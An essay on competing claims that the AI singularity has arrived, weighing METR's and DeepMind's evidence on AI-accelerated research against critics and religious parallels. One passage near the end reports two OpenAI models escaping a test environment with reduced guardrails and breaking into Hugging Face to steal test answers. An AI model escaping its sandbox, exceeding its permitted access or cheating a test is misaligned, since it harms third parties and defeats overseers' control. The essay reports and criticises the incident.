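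Two days before Musk's announcement of 22 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'* quotes Musk as writing, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he was replying to a joke that a nineteenth-century question about where a function equals zero now affected the value of a trillion-dollar company.

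The table compares the statements with the four senses.

| Statement | Growth | Intelligence explosion | Prediction | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman, June 2025 | yes, as a smooth curve | only a "larval" form | mostly given up | denied |
| Musk, January 2026 | yes | machines surpass people | no, he forecasts abundance | no |
| Hassabis, May and June 2026 | yes, with numbers | not yet | no | no |
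| Altman, July 2026 | not stated | implied, but his timetable says later | no, he expects it to be "awesome" | no |
| Musk, November 2026 | not stated | superintelligence, but no self-improvement | no | no |

Nobody in the table claims the meaning sense, and nobody seriously claims the prediction sense. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also shows why claiming the meaning sense would be strange. Few people expected the proof in 2026, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, credited it to an "alien mind that we don't understand". But people had asked the question in their own terms, and anyone who understood it also understood the answer, that the conjecture is true.

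### What LeCun, Huang and others replied

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk within hours. He pointed out that no car can yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. He added that robots cannot match an eight-year-old. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that he called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". Other users replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars were carrying paying customers.

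LeCun is right by Good's definition, which covers all intellectual activities, because proving a theorem, however great, is only one of them. His examples are much less relevant to the intelligence explosion, because a system that cannot drive might still be excellent at designing AI systems. They would matter if the self-improvement loop also depended on physical work, such as building chip factories.

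News reports set a remark by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, that talk of a singularity is "all made up" against Altman's announcement, but Huang wasn't replying to it. His interview was published on 23 July, two days before Altman's podcast came out. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic 'complete nonsense'* describes the remark as a jab at executives who spend too much time on science fiction. Huang does not seem to doubt the technology, since he had said in March that human-level AI had effectively arrived. He gave no argument against any of the four senses. Nvidia also sells more chips if customers are excited about AI and governments aren't worried about it.

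Other critics set a condition that none of the four senses requires. Brian Jackson, of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a real singularity AI would set its own goals and sustain itself. Good's machines need only design better machines, and they could do so on instructions from people. The philosopher Bostrom raised a more relevant objection. He saw "first stirrings" of self-improvement but said that today's systems cannot keep learning as they work. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes a remark comparing such a system to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

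The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the executives had defined the word, which was slightly unfair to Hassabis. Marcus tried several definitions, including loss of control, a merger of people with machines, and Good's, and found that the present met none of them. He wrote this before the Riemann proof, but the proof much affects only Good's definition.

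### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that in August people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computers that train new models. An intelligence explosion could begin before that changes, if AI speeds up the people who build it and the better AI they build speeds them up further.

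METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, looked for this inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, using test scores, training data and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and credited about 80% of the speed-up to AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help.

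Anthropic's employees had guessed in polls that the latest model made them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because one person's gain is not the whole company's. A 12-fold gain on some tasks could still mean a much smaller gain overall. If AI does 55% of the work 12 times faster and the other 45% takes as long as before, the whole job takes about half as long. Even if AI did its 55% instantly, the job would go only 2.2 times as fast. An intelligence explosion would require speeding up the other 45% as well.

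In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its research from start to finish, in a safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, contrasts the report with a claim by Google's co-founder Sergey Brin that the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement. AI already wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's working code, but the share of code changes that staff handed over to it completely had risen only from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. DeepMind's index of progress, which combines 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, a difference the company did not consider statistically significant.

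These findings conflict less than the headlines suggest. DeepMind's index was rising 1.3 times as fast as before, which is the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. A few months of noisy scores cannot distinguish a speed-up of that size from none, so a non-significant result does not rule one out. The companies may also really differ. DeepMind credited Argon's high scores to investment and computing power. However, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now heads the lab, said at the end of November that self-improvement was driving the lab's recent gains. His interview is weaker evidence than the lab's own index.

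METR's other measure, which covers the whole industry, is the length of the longest task that AI completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Before 2024 this length grew about threefold a year, doubling every seven or eight months. An analysis of METR's 2026 data puts the growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that such tasks are too tidy because researchers pick ones that a computer can mark. He reports that OpenAI's records of its own work show AI's reach growing much more slowly from June to October than the charts imply. He used little data from Anthropic, where METR found the speed-up, because the company has not published comparable records.

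A doubling time that has halved once is real acceleration, but it fits a switch to a steeper exponential just as well as the approach to a singularity, which requires doubling times that keep shrinking. METR's chart of Anthropic's progress is ambiguous in the same way. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the line as becoming about twice as steep around October 2025. A self-reinforcing loop should keep making the line steeper, and one year is a short time in which to see that.

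The dates of Anthropic's releases show how such a pattern can stop. According to figures compiled by Forbes and cited by Shivam, the company took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next leading model, then 73. Each gap was about 40% of the one before. Had this continued, the next gaps would have been 29 days, 12 days and 5 days, and infinitely many models would have come out within seven weeks. Instead, the gap in 2026 has averaged about 60 days. This looks like Ord's minimum generation time, though version numbers are partly a matter of marketing and are a poor measure of how much better each model is.

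METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this because it had changed its mind several times during the work. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The evidence so far suggests that AI is helping to build better AI, probably by a useful amount in at least one company, but nobody has shown that the help is compounding.

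### The rapture of the nerds

"I've been waiting for this my whole life," Altman said on the July podcast. Many critics think this sounds like religion. Some American Protestants expect the Rapture, when God will suddenly lift believers up to heaven. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) mocks the singularity as the Rapture for nerds, and others soon changed the phrase to "the rapture of the nerds".

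Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison in detail in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Ancient Jewish and Christian writers who felt powerless in a corrupt world expected God to replace it with a perfect one, where the faithful would live in new and glorious bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In their books, the corrupt world is biology, with its slow brains and death, and the new body is a machine or a program. In a 2012 essay, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot compared the hope of living forever as software with older beliefs in life after death, and asked whether that hope was science or faith.

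Executives now use this vocabulary in their arguments too. According to Gameblog's *« J'ai attendu ça toute ma vie »* (2026), Altman wants AI in the hands of the people instead of a single model that becomes a "machine God". Huang had earlier dismissed the idea of "god AI", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*.

Defenders answer that where an idea comes from does not settle whether it is true. Philosophers call the opposite assumption the genetic fallacy. For example, Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the Big Bang theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis. The theory was accepted because of evidence from helium, deuterium and the microwave background, regardless of Lemaître's faith.

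The comparison with religion is still useful as a warning about bias. People who want to escape death have a motive to believe that rescue will come in time, and Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045. Kevin Kelly made this suspicion testable by claiming that forecasters tend to place the great change just before the end of their own lives. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked the claim in 2012 against a collection of AI forecasts and found no such pattern. They found a different bias, with forecasters of any age favouring dates 15 to 25 years ahead.

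The religious parallel also fits some of the four senses better than others. A doubling time is nothing like a prophecy, because METR can publish a new figure next year that contradicts the old one. The claim that everything we care about will lose its meaning, in a world we can say nothing about, is much more like a prophecy, because no result could count against it.

### Who answers for an unknowable future

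In 2010 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier complained in *The New York Times* that the idea of artificial intelligence lets people avoid accountability by pretending that machines have taken over human responsibilities. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended the charge to the pursuit of human-level AI, which they traced to a bundle of movements that includes the Extropians and the Singularitarians. They argued that its supporters use talk of safety and of benefiting humanity to evade accountability.

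The charge had a concrete case in July 2026. Two of OpenAI's models, running in an internal test with safety guardrails deliberately reduced, escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions over several days. James Barrat, who has long warned about AI, took the breach as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control". Marcus answered that a person at OpenAI had launched the test and that a physical barrier between the models and the internet would have prevented the break-in. Two Sydney professors, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, called it "a gross failure of security governance", as quoted in The Week. Treating the break-in as a sign of the singularity makes it something that happened to OpenAI, rather than a failure of governance that somebody there should have prevented.

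The makers of a smarter mind are still responsible for the harm it does, even if its behaviour is unpredictable. Someone who keeps a tiger has to pay for the harm it does, even if nobody could have known which day it would escape. Nobody could have guessed 17,600 steps in advance, but OpenAI only needed to foresee that weakening the safeguards on an AI that is good at hacking, and asking it to hack, was likely to cause some kind of trouble.

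Calling the change gentle can be as much an excuse as calling it unknowable. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing his views, then accused him of trying to convince people that everything would be fine, when by default it would not. Huang, by contrast, suggested in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) that some companies talk up the dangers because they hope for regulations that favour them.

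Defenders of the idea reply that most of its main proponents drew the opposite conclusion from it. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people were free to set the initial conditions, and Bostrom rejected complete unpredictability in 1998 partly because it would leave nobody a reason to try. Altman's essay lists solving the problem of AI's aims as the first thing to do. In July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing the work down. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, explained that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which is an honest description of the problem but also what any of those actors would say if it wanted to continue.

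The most persuasive reply is a commitment that outsiders can check. Anthropic has committed to making its models harder to steal and monitoring everything that happens in its AI development by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one, if it ever does. It then let METR look for that acceleration. But Anthropic had the right to censor the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying the details could help other developers go faster. People at both organisations have seen the evidence, but the public has to take METR's word for much of the argument.
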